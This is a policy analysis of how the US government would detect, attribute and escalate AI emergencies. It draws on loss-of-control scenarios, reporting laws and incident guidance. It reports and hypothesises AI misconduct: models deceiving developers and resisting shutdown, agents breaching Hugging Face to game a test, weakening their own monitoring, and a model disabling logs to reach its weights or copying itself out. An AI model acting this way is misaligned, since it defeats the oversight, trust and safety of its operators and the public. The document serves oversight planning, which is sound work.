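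In August 2026 Anthropic stated that it did not believe it had reached the threshold. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, checked this claim using internal data and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that the models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Nearly four months after that July date, the company and its reviewers still had not settled whether the models had crossed it. In the loss-of-control scenario, the whole period of explosive progress may be shorter than that.

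### Shorter scenarios

Wasil and colleagues sketch five other cases in a paragraph each. In one, a model does five to ten years of military research in one year. In another, a model takes over nearly all the work of an intelligence service and runs five to ten times faster. In a third, the United States and a rival come into conflict over computing power and other AI resources, perhaps over Taiwan because of its role in making chips.

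The remaining two scenarios are harder to fit to the procedure. In one, the leaders of an AI company use a very powerful model to overthrow the government. The model does exactly what its operators want, so tests for loss of control would not detect a problem. The executives who would normally report a danger are causing it, so a warning would have to come from other staff or from outsiders.

In the other, the United States is on course to build AI that could undermine nuclear deterrence, which rests on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack. A rival such as China might see this as a threat to its position as a world power. War could begin before the system exists, and testing finished models would give no warning of it. The last moment to prevent the war depends on what the rival believes about American progress, so diplomacy is the obvious preventive measure.

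### The five assumptions and the record to December 2026

The first assumption is that AI progress could accelerate rapidly once AI systems can do AI research. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an 11-week investigation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen at about 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, and that staff with access to the best internal model feel about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR thinks the true acceleration could be between 1.3 and 3 times, and attributes about 80% of it to AI, as Rodriguez reports. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

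The gap between a doubling and a factor of 12 looks like a contradiction, but Cotra shows how both could be right:

- A model's capability depends on the computing power that goes into training it and on how efficiently its algorithms use that power. If computing power grows at the old rate and overall progress still doubles, the algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3 times, and widens this to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.
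- Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from experiments, which also need computing power. If both matter equally and only labour increases, progress grows with the square root of labour. A two- to threefold gain then takes four to nine times as much labour.
- Researchers use up the easy ideas first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more labour over time. That brings her rough estimate to about ten times.

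The staff's figure of 12 and the scenario's tenfold speed-up therefore measure different things. Wasil and colleagues don't define their measure precisely, but they write about the pace of research, not the productivity of individuals. On that reading, Anthropic in October 2026 was close to where the fictional company stood with its older model, before the emergency began.

Observers disagree about whether AI's growing role in research is the start of a self-improving loop or a case of people using better tools, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* gives some support to both views. It estimates that by October 2026 the company's agents independently completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, twice the share in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours. It also describes people as still central to the work. Naam, in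 *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such workplace data that the best-known forecasts greatly overestimate the length of tasks AI can handle in real research, and that the error is growing.

It is now clear that AI speeds up AI research, but not that the process will run out of control. The doubling is enough reason for planners to treat the first stage of the scenario as already happening.

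Events have supported the second assumption, that dangerous abilities could arrive along with useful ones. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because of preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI had intended its latest models for general deployment, not as weapons.

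The third is that the most powerful systems could be agents with goals that shape their actions. They are certainly agents, since Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes systems that run code and hand hours of work to other agents. It is harder to establish whether they have lasting goals of their own. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. The agents did serious harm that nobody had ordered, which is alarming enough to justify planning for such cases, but the incident doesn't show that they had a long-term plan.

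Developers have largely conceded the fourth assumption, that abilities could outpace techniques for controlling them. OpenAI wrote in September that it could not assume safety work would keep up, and that it did not yet know a safe way to reach full self-improvement. It has since reported that time spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September. That figure measures effort, and the company could double that time without closing the gap between abilities and control.

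The fifth assumption, that developers may be unable to control what goals their agents acquire, is the hardest to check. Gruetzemacher points to research in which AI systems schemed, deceived people and resisted shutdown. These results show that developers do not fully control their systems' behaviour, but they do not establish how a much more capable system would behave, which the takeover scenario depends on.

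### Details that now look dated

Two details of the scenario are out of date. ChatGPT alone has since passed its user count, and Wasil and colleagues measured the older model against software benchmarks from 2024. A planner writing today would do better to state what share of a company's real tasks the model completes unaided, because Naam's criticism applies to any scenario that uses test scores to infer how well a model can do real work.

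In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting rules, and his administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

Developers' public attitudes have moved furthest from the first scenario, in which the leaders refuse to slow down. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Google DeepMind also supported Amodei's call, while Trump opposed it, according to The Indian Express.

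Even so, the competitive pressure in the scenario looks realistic. Amodei made his appeal while METR was finding that his company's progress had doubled. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, which the fictional company would not have done. But OpenAI reported that when it restricted Astra in August, the computing power allotted to such models for this kind of work fell by 59% in a week, and increased use by other models made up about 85% of the drop. An official who orders a company to halt one dangerous model should therefore ask what the company will do with the freed computing power.

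### Objections to the scenarios

The ending of the loss-of-control story is speculative. In one version, the model designs weapons that the US government feels pressure to deploy, and the weapons then turn on people. In another, the model sets up a smaller AI system in a data centre outside the company's supervision, and that system designs and releases a biological weapon. Wasil and colleagues reply that the stories are illustrations and not forecasts, and they name other routes, such as attacks on infrastructure or a gradual accumulation of resources. This is a good answer for detection, since officials would look for the same early signs whichever ending they had in mind. It is less convincing for the most drastic remedies. A government would hardly take over an industry to prevent a moderate accident, so the case for a takeover depends on how seriously one takes the catastrophic ending.

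Wasil and colleagues also chose the cases themselves, and they don't claim to cover every kind of threat. Prevention matters most in two of their three scenarios partly because they picked two in which the weights get out. Response would have counted for more if they had included a faulty model that disabled hospitals. The first two scenarios also share a model and most of their background, so they are not independent tests. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) draws on a wider range, placing 12 scenarios from the literature on a scale of severity. A larger sample would give a better idea of how often prevention matters most, but prevention would still matter in these two cases because nobody can recall a copied file.

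Nationalisation is the most contested of the proposals. Wasil and colleagues argue that private companies could not protect such weights from states or escape the pressure to cut corners. A secure national laboratory, with security clearances and computers cut off from outside networks, could protect the weights. It would not necessarily remove the pressure to cut corners, and Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that an American project without an agreement with China could turn into a race that leaves scientists too little time for safety. It would also put the most powerful models under the control of a few officials, which raises much the same worry as their scenario of a coup by a company.

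Others reject the secrecy that such a project would require. After the July incident, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that AI safety needs open collaboration and broad access for defenders, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). That approach could help victims of an attack repair their systems, but it conflicts with the release limits in the biological scenario. Wasil and colleagues present their account of nationalisation as speculation about what a president might do. For now, they recommend only that officials begin to outline how a national or international project would work, including how it would detect unauthorised AI development elsewhere.

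## Testing detection: would the government notice, and could it find the cause?

In the three worked scenarios, company staff or intelligence agencies learned of the danger first. Testing detection means finding out how that knowledge would reach the government. For each channel, a planner needs to know what it would reveal, how early, who runs it today and how it could fail.

In September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, therefore appears in newer documents as CAISSI.

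### Government evaluation before release

Evaluators give a model tasks, such as finding flaws in software, and measure how well it does. These tests could reveal a dangerous ability months before the model's public release, provided the developer gives evaluators access to its best internal version with the safeguards removed. When Wasil and colleagues wrote in 2024, developers gave such access voluntarily, and federal law still doesn't require it.

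CAISI is part of NIST, the government's standards institute. It has voluntary agreements with the frontier developers and a mandate to lead evaluations of AI abilities that matter for national security, including hacking and biology, according to Horizon's June 2026 survey, *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*

That month the president created a second route, centred on the National Security Agency (NSA). Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out three steps:

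1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities.
2. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask for a decision while a model is still in development.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom it can choose together with officials.

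All of this is voluntary for developers, and the order rules out using it as a basis for compulsory licensing. The agencies had 60 days to design the scheme. Officials discussed it with the leading companies on 4 August but had no plan to publish the details, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy. A planner without a security clearance can't check whether the model in a scenario would cross the threshold.

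The published order alone shows several gaps. The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen might never be covered. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offers two days still complies. The period is counted back from a planned release, but the model in the loss-of-control scenario becomes dangerous while the company is using it internally. That model could also detect when it was being tested, so a reassuring result would be weak evidence that it was safe.

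OpenAI and others in the industry wanted a civilian agency to do the evaluations, Horizon reports, but the order gives NIST only a consulting role. The NSA has some of the government's best hackers, but CAISI's mandate is broader. If the NSA's work replaces CAISI's instead of adding to it, the government could learn more about hacking and less about biology. A draft bill from June 2026 would formally authorise CAISI and give it $100 million a year, though the bill's chances are doubtful, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

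### What developers have to report

No federal law clearly requires a company to report that its AI has broken out of its controls, according to Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*. The main American duties come from the states. California's law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

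- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

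Here, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

Most of the early warnings in the three scenarios would not have to be reported. A foreign state could steal the weights without triggering a report, as long as nobody was hurt. A model that copied itself to rented computers would count only if it had also deceived its developer in the way the law describes. A model's ability to help with biological weapons would not count as an incident.

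Unlike the 2024 federal rules, SB 53 also covers behaviour outside formal safety tests. Deception by an AI model during ordinary work can be a reportable incident, but the law excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it.

Test results can still reach the state by another route. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, but they can wait until the day of release, which in the biological scenario is the last day anyone could still act.

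The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. A developer that built an equally capable model with less computing power would not have to report incidents, though the law encourages it to.

Federal officials may not see the reports either. California may share them with the federal government but doesn't have to, and it must first strongly consider trade secrets and security, according to the law's text at Counsel Stack. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public can't get them through records requests. The California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first annual summary as due on 1 January 2027. The summary will be anonymous and aggregated.

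New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the beginning of 2027, both cut the reporting deadline to 72 hours. But they use essentially the same definition, and Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly met it. The laws will speed up reports of serious harm without giving officials much more warning of it.

In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". These include deaths and injuries, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringements of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property. It is unclear whether an intrusion that causes none of these harms qualifies. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. An American company could therefore have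 to tell the EU about an event that it has no federal duty to report at home.

The US government has a much broader definition, but only in voluntary guidance. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become such an incident. The agencies ask companies to report incidents and near-misses to CAISI and the NSA, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

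This may change. The Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump set up in October 2026, has put Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, in charge of building a system for AI companies to give early warning of breaches and other problems. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the group told companies it would not tolerate "delayed notification", but did not discuss new laws or rules at its first formal meeting. The group's 120 days end around mid-February 2027. OpenAI has also introduced its own framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, according to *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026).

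The California definition is too narrow because it leaves out the theft of a frontier model. Adding thefts and escapes that have not yet hurt anyone would produce few extra reports. There is still an argument for keeping the legal duties narrow, because a small office that received every odd result from every developer would struggle to spot the few that mattered, and a company that had to report whatever it found might look less hard.

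None of these incident duties covers the first warning sign in the loss-of-control scenario, a sudden, large speedup in the company's research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the government to have more insight into how far companies have automated their AI research.

### People inside the companies

Researchers who use a model every day may notice things that no formal test covers. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an agency interview staff at the top three to five developers, perhaps monthly, about which abilities impressed or worried them most, how much AI was speeding up their research, and what the safety culture was like. The June order doesn't give this job to anyone. Even with monthly interviews, something an employee noticed the day after one might not reach the agency for a month. Staff might also be guarded with an official whom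 their employer had let into the building.

Resident inspectors, like those stationed at American nuclear plants, could hear of a problem within hours. Neither SB 53 nor the June order provides for them, but some companies have moved in this direction. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive offered independent auditors permanent access equal to that of the company's own staff, according to *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams. In November, Zvi's *AI #195* mentioned that OpenAI had "somewhat embedded evaluators". Six companies also promised audits and third-party evaluations in a voluntary accord with the White House.

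Auditors help the government detect a danger only if they can report it to the government. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, suggested that auditors could report to company boards, while officials would keep the ability to check compliance. This could fail in the loss-of-control scenario, where the company's leaders have already refused to slow down. Auditors under the Illinois law check whether a company follows its own safety framework, as Transformer explains, so they could approve a company whose framework does not cover the danger.

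Whistleblowers can alert the government without going through company leadership. SB 53 prohibits developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop covered employees from reporting to California's attorney general or a federal authority. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a company that ignores the law's binding safety requirements is breaking California law. The second ground may therefore be easier to use, since an employee who knows that the company hid a reportable incident would not have to prove how dangerous the model was.

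The protection is weaker for someone who has only seen strange behaviour and isn't sure what it means. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, which could help the company fix a problem but doesn't inform the government.

A worried employee also needs somebody to call. Wasil and colleagues want at least one hotline with staff who can recognise an AI emergency, and suggest adding such staff to existing lines at CISA, the Department of Homeland Security or the FBI. California must give developers and members of the public a way to report critical safety incidents, but anyone who uses it has to explain why the event qualifies, which is hard for an engineer who has only a suspicion.

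### Intelligence and open sources

Intelligence agencies can warn of a planned theft, and they may also be the only source of early information about a dangerous model in a country whose developers don't report to Washington. According to Horizon, a June 2026 national security memorandum makes the Director of National Intelligence responsible for setting priorities for collecting and analyzing intelligence on foreign AI. But this work focuses on other countries, so it would probably miss an American company's model misbehaving on the company's own computers.

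Open sources include research papers, online forums and records of hardware purchases. Chip orders might reveal a secret project, and people who have tried a new way to remove a model's safeguards might describe it in forum posts. In the biological scenario, such evidence would appear after the release, too late to prevent it, but could still give hospitals and laboratories some warning. Anyone can do this monitoring, so a planner should ask which office does it and who reads the results.

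The June order also created a clearinghouse for AI developers and the operators of essential services to share information about software vulnerabilities that AI has found, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Hospitals and power companies could patch their systems sooner, but they would not necessarily learn that a model had started attacking systems by itself.

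### One discovery, day by day

Suppose that on Monday 4 January 2027 an engineer at a large Californian AI developer is investigating why some overnight experiments ran slowly. She discovers that an unreleased model has been switching off the logs for some of its jobs. While the logs were off, it tried to get into the server that stores its weights. Nobody was testing the model, it has not left the company's network, and nobody is hurt.

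| Day | Channel | What the government would learn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Resident inspector | Probably everything, if the government had one there |
| Any day | Voluntary report to CAISI and the NSA | Whatever the company chose to tell |
| Any day | Whistleblower | The engineer's account, if she took the risk and knew whom to call |
| 1 | California's 24-hour rule | Nothing, because nobody is in imminent danger |
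| 3 | New York and Illinois laws | An incident report, if the company decided that the event qualified |
| 15 | California's ordinary deadline | The same, on the same condition |
| By about 30 | Monthly staff interviews | Probably the main facts, if such a programme existed |
| By about 90 | California's quarterly summary | A summary, if the company had assessed the risk |
| Up to 30 days before release to partners | NSA benchmark | How well the model can hack, but not what it did in January |
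| 362 | California's annual report | At most, an anonymous entry in the totals |

Foreign intelligence collection would probably never pick up the news, and it would appear in open sources only if somebody leaked it. The EU's AI Office would probably not hear about it either, because the model has not caused any of the harms in the definition.

The legal deadlines depend on the company's own judgement. The model clearly deceived its developer, but the company has to report this only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the company decides that it does, state officials should know within days. Otherwise, the company may not have to send anything until a summary in April. It could also argue that the 15 days begin only when an internal investigation has established what happened.

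If events moved as fast as in the loss-of-control scenario, a report on day 3 might come early enough, but a summary on day 90 could easily be too late. The report on day 15 goes to a state emergency office, so federal officials would have to wait for California to forward it.

Changing one detail of this case can change the result. If the engineer had instead found that the model could give expert advice on making a virus more dangerous, there would be no incident to report on any date. If the model had succeeded in copying its weights to a rented server, the company would find it harder to deny that the risk had risen, but the copying would still not be reportable unless somebody was hurt. Making near-misses reportable within 72 hours would bring the first compulsory notice in the original case forward to day 3 and leave the company less room to argue.

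### Finding the cause

The first report of an incident may also come from a victim who does not know who is responsible. Hugging Face, for instance, detected and contained the July 2026 intrusion before OpenAI traced it to its own models, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. Investigators then have to work out whether the attacker is a foreign state, a criminal or an AI agent acting by itself.

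Signs that an AI did the hacking don't settle this, because all three could involve the same model. Investigators also need to know who was running it and whether anyone told it to attack. The evidence is spread among several organisations:

| Evidence | Who usually has it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in, cloud and network logs | The victim | What the intruder did, when, and through which accounts |
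| Customer records for rented computers | The cloud provider | Who was paying for the machines |
| The agent's instructions, actions and recorded reasoning | Whoever ran the agent, often the developer | Whether somebody ordered the attack |
| Model weights and saved versions from training | The developer | Whether somebody tampered with the model, and whether it behaves the same way again |
| Intercepted communications | Intelligence agencies | Whether a foreign state planned the attack |

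Motive can provide early clues. A criminal will often demand money, and a spy may try to stay hidden. An AI agent acting by itself may take things that are useful only for the task it was given. In the Hugging Face case, the models were looking for data that would improve their score on a test. But a state can pretend to be a criminal, so these clues can help investigators decide which logs to request but can't establish who or what was responsible.

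It is especially hard to show that nobody ordered the agent's action. NIST, NSA and CISA call an action uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. An action counts as instructed if an attacker caused it by hiding a command in a web page that the agent read or by training a secret trigger into the model. Investigators therefore need a full record of what the agent read and access to the model's weights to check for tampering. Even then, failing to find a hidden trigger would not prove that there wasn't one.

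The October guidance asks developers to keep most of this evidence. According to National Law Review, it covers the weights, saved versions from training, network logs, and actions the system blocked. The logs should have reliable times and be hard to alter, and people should verify the key facts. Developers should also cross-check them with models from a different family, presumably because a related model might share the same faults.

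The victim's records are valuable because the agent's operator doesn't control them. An executive at the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that companies should treat an agent's reports about itself as claims, not evidence, since agents have weakened their own monitoring before. He also criticises the guidance for leaving out the accounts and access tokens through which agents act. His company has a commercial interest in the subject, but the criticism is reasonable because, without records of those accounts and tokens, a victim may be unable to connect its own logs with the developer's.

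If a foreign state is running stolen weights, or a criminal is running a downloaded open model, the original developer has no logs of what the model is doing. Investigators then have to rely on the victim, the cloud provider and intelligence agencies. An American developer can at least search its own records to rule out the copies it is running itself, and that search is worth requesting on the first day.

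The expertise needed is also split among agencies. The FBI leads investigations of computer intrusions, while the NSA and CAISI know more about frontier models. CISA, which would help defend victims, had lost about a third of its staff in the year before Horizon's survey. In November 2026 the Justice Department announced an AI task force that includes the FBI and its National Security Division. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes the task force's targets as foreign states, international criminal organisations, and people or companies that break the law. An AI agent acting on no one's instructions doesn't fit easily into any of these groups.

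Technical standards for such investigations are still in development. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a meeting in May with more than 400 participants and lists evidence collection among the areas for future work. NIST also plans to examine whether its guidance on logs should cover AI forensics, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

Even before the standards are ready, planners can test whether an investigation could begin. They can give the FBI invented victim logs and ask whom it would call at each major developer to match those logs with the agent's records. The developers can then say how long they keep those records and how many hours they would need to produce them.

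## Testing escalation: would a warning reach someone with the authority to act?

Suppose the developer in the January case is open about what happened and, on the evening of Monday 4 January, tells CAISI and the NSA that an unreleased model has been switching off its logs and has tried to get into the server that stores its weights. The government knows within a day but may still do nothing. The official on duty may mistake the message for an internal IT problem at the company. A colleague who understands it may forward it to an office that can't act, or several offices may each assume that another has taken charge.

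A detection test can succeed even if the warning never reaches anyone with the authority to act. To test escalation, a planner follows the warning from person to person until it reaches someone who can give an order, and records how long that takes. Wasil and colleagues want the government to halt a dangerous project within 48 hours of the warning signs, so a warning that sits in inboxes for two days leaves no time to act.

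### Who is responsible in Washington

In June 2026 Horizon described the AI security work of about ten departments and agencies. Command of an AI emergency was not among the tasks it listed. Each of the main offices could reasonably pass the January warning on to somebody else:

| Office | Main work on AI security | Why it might pass the warning on |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Tests models for dangerous abilities | It understands the finding but has only voluntary agreements with developers |
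| NSA | Decides which models count as covered frontier models; helps willing companies protect their technology | No foreign state is involved and nobody has stolen anything |
| CISA | Defends civilian federal networks; advises 16 critical infrastructure sectors | No federal network or essential service is in trouble |
| Treasury | Protects the financial sector; leads the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | No bank is in trouble |
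| FBI | Investigates computer intrusions | The model stayed on its developer's own network, so there may be no crime |
| Director of National Intelligence | Sets priorities for intelligence on foreign AI | The developer is American |

None of these reasons is foolish, and that is how a warning can end up without an owner.

It isn't obvious which White House office could settle the matter. Horizon describes power there as somewhat informal and quick to shift. The chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was a central figure in the response to AI security problems earlier in the year. The Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly led much of the drafting of the June executive order, but it has only a few dozen staff and had recently lost some of its AI specialists. The National Security Council, which traditionally coordinates national security policy for the president, got no role in that order.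 An official who learned whom to contact under an earlier administration might well call the council first.

Responsibilities also change quickly. Treasury had very little to do with AI policy six months before the June order gave it two leading roles. In June the Director of National Intelligence was responsible for foreign AI, and by October the Director was chairing a task force on all AI. CISA was on its third acting director. Horizon would expect other offices to take the lead if the danger were biological. A contact list for AI emergencies therefore needs a date, and somebody has to call the numbers every few months.

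### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Its chair is Jay Clayton, who became Director of National Intelligence on 3 August. *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* (Hindustan Times) lists three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Defense Department and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries are also members, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026).

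The group adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. That started the 120-day period for its work (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), which would end on 12 February 2027. Its report will go to Trump and Wiles and is to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation.

The group has divided some of the work. Stan reported that Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross run a working group on the voluntary accord that AI companies signed in September, while Michael builds the early-warning system for companies. The president's science advisers will write a separate study of cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The Justice Department's main point of contact with the group is its own AI task force, according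 to the law firm Bracewell.

Incident reporting matters most for escalation. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the group is to examine how companies report breaches and hacks today and how the government could respond better with its existing powers. The charter also raises the question of whether to make such reports compulsory. MeriTalk (2026) reported that Clayton has called the reporting process a central priority. He also said officials had told Anthropic to help the organisations affected after its AI agents submitted visa applications to the State Department during tests. So at least one warning has led to an instruction. The agents submitted the applications between May and August, and a planner would want to know the day an official first heard of them and the day officials gave the instruction.

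If it works, Michael's system could remove much of the confusion in the table by giving companies one place to send warnings, run by an official who would work with people who have direct access to the president. But under the October guidance, companies are already asked to report to CAISI and the NSA. Unless the new system replaces that route or connects to it, companies will have three places to report the same warning. It is also unclear what happens after a warning arrives, because the group is publicly described as coordinating agencies and recommending policy, not as commanding a response.

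Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative lacks a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce real protections or serve as a public-relations exercise. Trahan's objection matters more for escalation, because officials and companies need time to learn whom to call, and a president can dissolve a task force, or lose interest in it, much faster than Congress can repeal a law. But Congress has not created a permanent body, and a temporary one can at least take calls this winter.

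Clayton expects rules to develop through dialogue and points to how financial regulators manage risk. According to *Who is Jay Clayton?* in Financial Express, his career was in corporate law, financial regulation and prosecution. Few people senior enough for the job would be AI researchers, so this hardly disqualifies him, but someone has to explain to him what a message about log files means and what he needs to decide. A planner should find out who that person is and whether they can be reached at weekends.

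The companies are setting up their own channel. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), they agreed after a meeting with officials to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and they want an independent board overseeing this work to meet by 31 January 2027. In the January case, the auditors may have been in place for only a few days, and the board may not have met yet.

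### Which severity level would the January incident get?

Duty officers often decide how far up to send a report with the help of a severity scale, which sorts incidents into levels. The United States has one for cyber incidents, the Cyber Incident Severity Schema. It forms part of the National Cyber Incident Response Plan, and the Greek news site ot.gr set out the levels from CISA's draft update of that plan:

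| Level | Colour | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Unconfirmed or insignificant |
| 1 | Green | Wider effects unlikely |
| 2 | Yellow | Wider effects possible |
| 3 | Orange | Measurable effect expected on, for example, national security, public safety or the economy |
| 4 | Red | Significant consequences expected |
| 5 | Black | Immediate threat to critical infrastructure, the stability of the government or lives |

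In the January case the model has damaged nothing, but officials could still assign a high level because the scale covers what they expect to happen as well as what has already happened. Judging what to expect takes knowledge that few duty officers have. On Monday evening, with only the company's message to go on, an officer would naturally choose white. Once the company has confirmed its account, an officer who sees the episode as a software fault would choose green. A specialist who has seen the model's test results and expects it to try again could argue for yellow or even orange. The same incident could therefore be rated at any of four levels, and the lower ones would give officials little reason to wake a cabinet member.

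If the model had succeeded in copying itself to a rented server, the case for orange would be stronger, but an officer would still have to predict a measurable effect when there were no victims. Black would be very hard to justify until the copy attacked something. If the engineer had instead found that the model gives expert advice on making a virus more dangerous, the scale would not help at all, because nobody would have broken into a computer.

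The scale works better for a ransomware attack on hospitals, because officials have seen dozens of similar cases and can guess the consequences. For AI, planners could add worked examples to the scale so that an officer can rate an incident without understanding the model. For instance, any confirmed attempt by a model to obtain its own weights could count as orange until a specialist says otherwise.

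### Triggers that do not wait for harm

A rule of this kind is a trigger, a condition officials agree on in advance that starts a plan once it is met. The most detailed published proposal for AI triggers is *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which aims to establish when an incident concerns more than one country.

They began with the rules that other fields use, including public health, nuclear safety, aviation, finance and cybersecurity, and with the reporting duties in California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. From these they chose the smallest set of criteria that would settle the question, preferring ones with a precedent elsewhere and ones that officials could apply with the information they would realistically have. They then arranged the criteria in a fixed order:

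1. Was AI a cause? If confidence is low, officials keep the case open and investigate.
2. Is the system in scope? The proposal excludes no field.
3. Has a model given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone taken the weights of a model that would be dangerous without its safeguards, with no confirmation that they are contained? Is the developer unable to confirm that it can intervene, correct the system or shut it down? One yes is enough to escalate at once.
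4. Does the incident share a root cause with another recent one? If so, officials add up the harm from both. The window is about 30 days for a shared technical cause, 60 for a similar use or group of victims, and 90 for similar behaviour in different models.
5. Has any single kind of harm reached "severe" or "catastrophic", the top two of five levels? If so, they escalate.
6. Has harm occurred in two or more countries, or is it spreading across a border in a way that needs action abroad or can't be undone? If so, they escalate.
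7. Is the incident contained, but with permanent damage that affects other countries? If so, they escalate.
8. Was it a near-miss that would have been severe, and could the same failure happen in other developers' systems? If so, they send an alert, which shares information or offers help without mobilising anyone.

The third step has a model in public health rules from the World Health Organization, which require a country to report a single case of smallpox or wild polio, however mild the outbreak looks. Gomez and colleagues would skip the assessment of harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its effects. For example, a developer whose model weights have been stolen knows about the theft but may never learn what the thief did with them.

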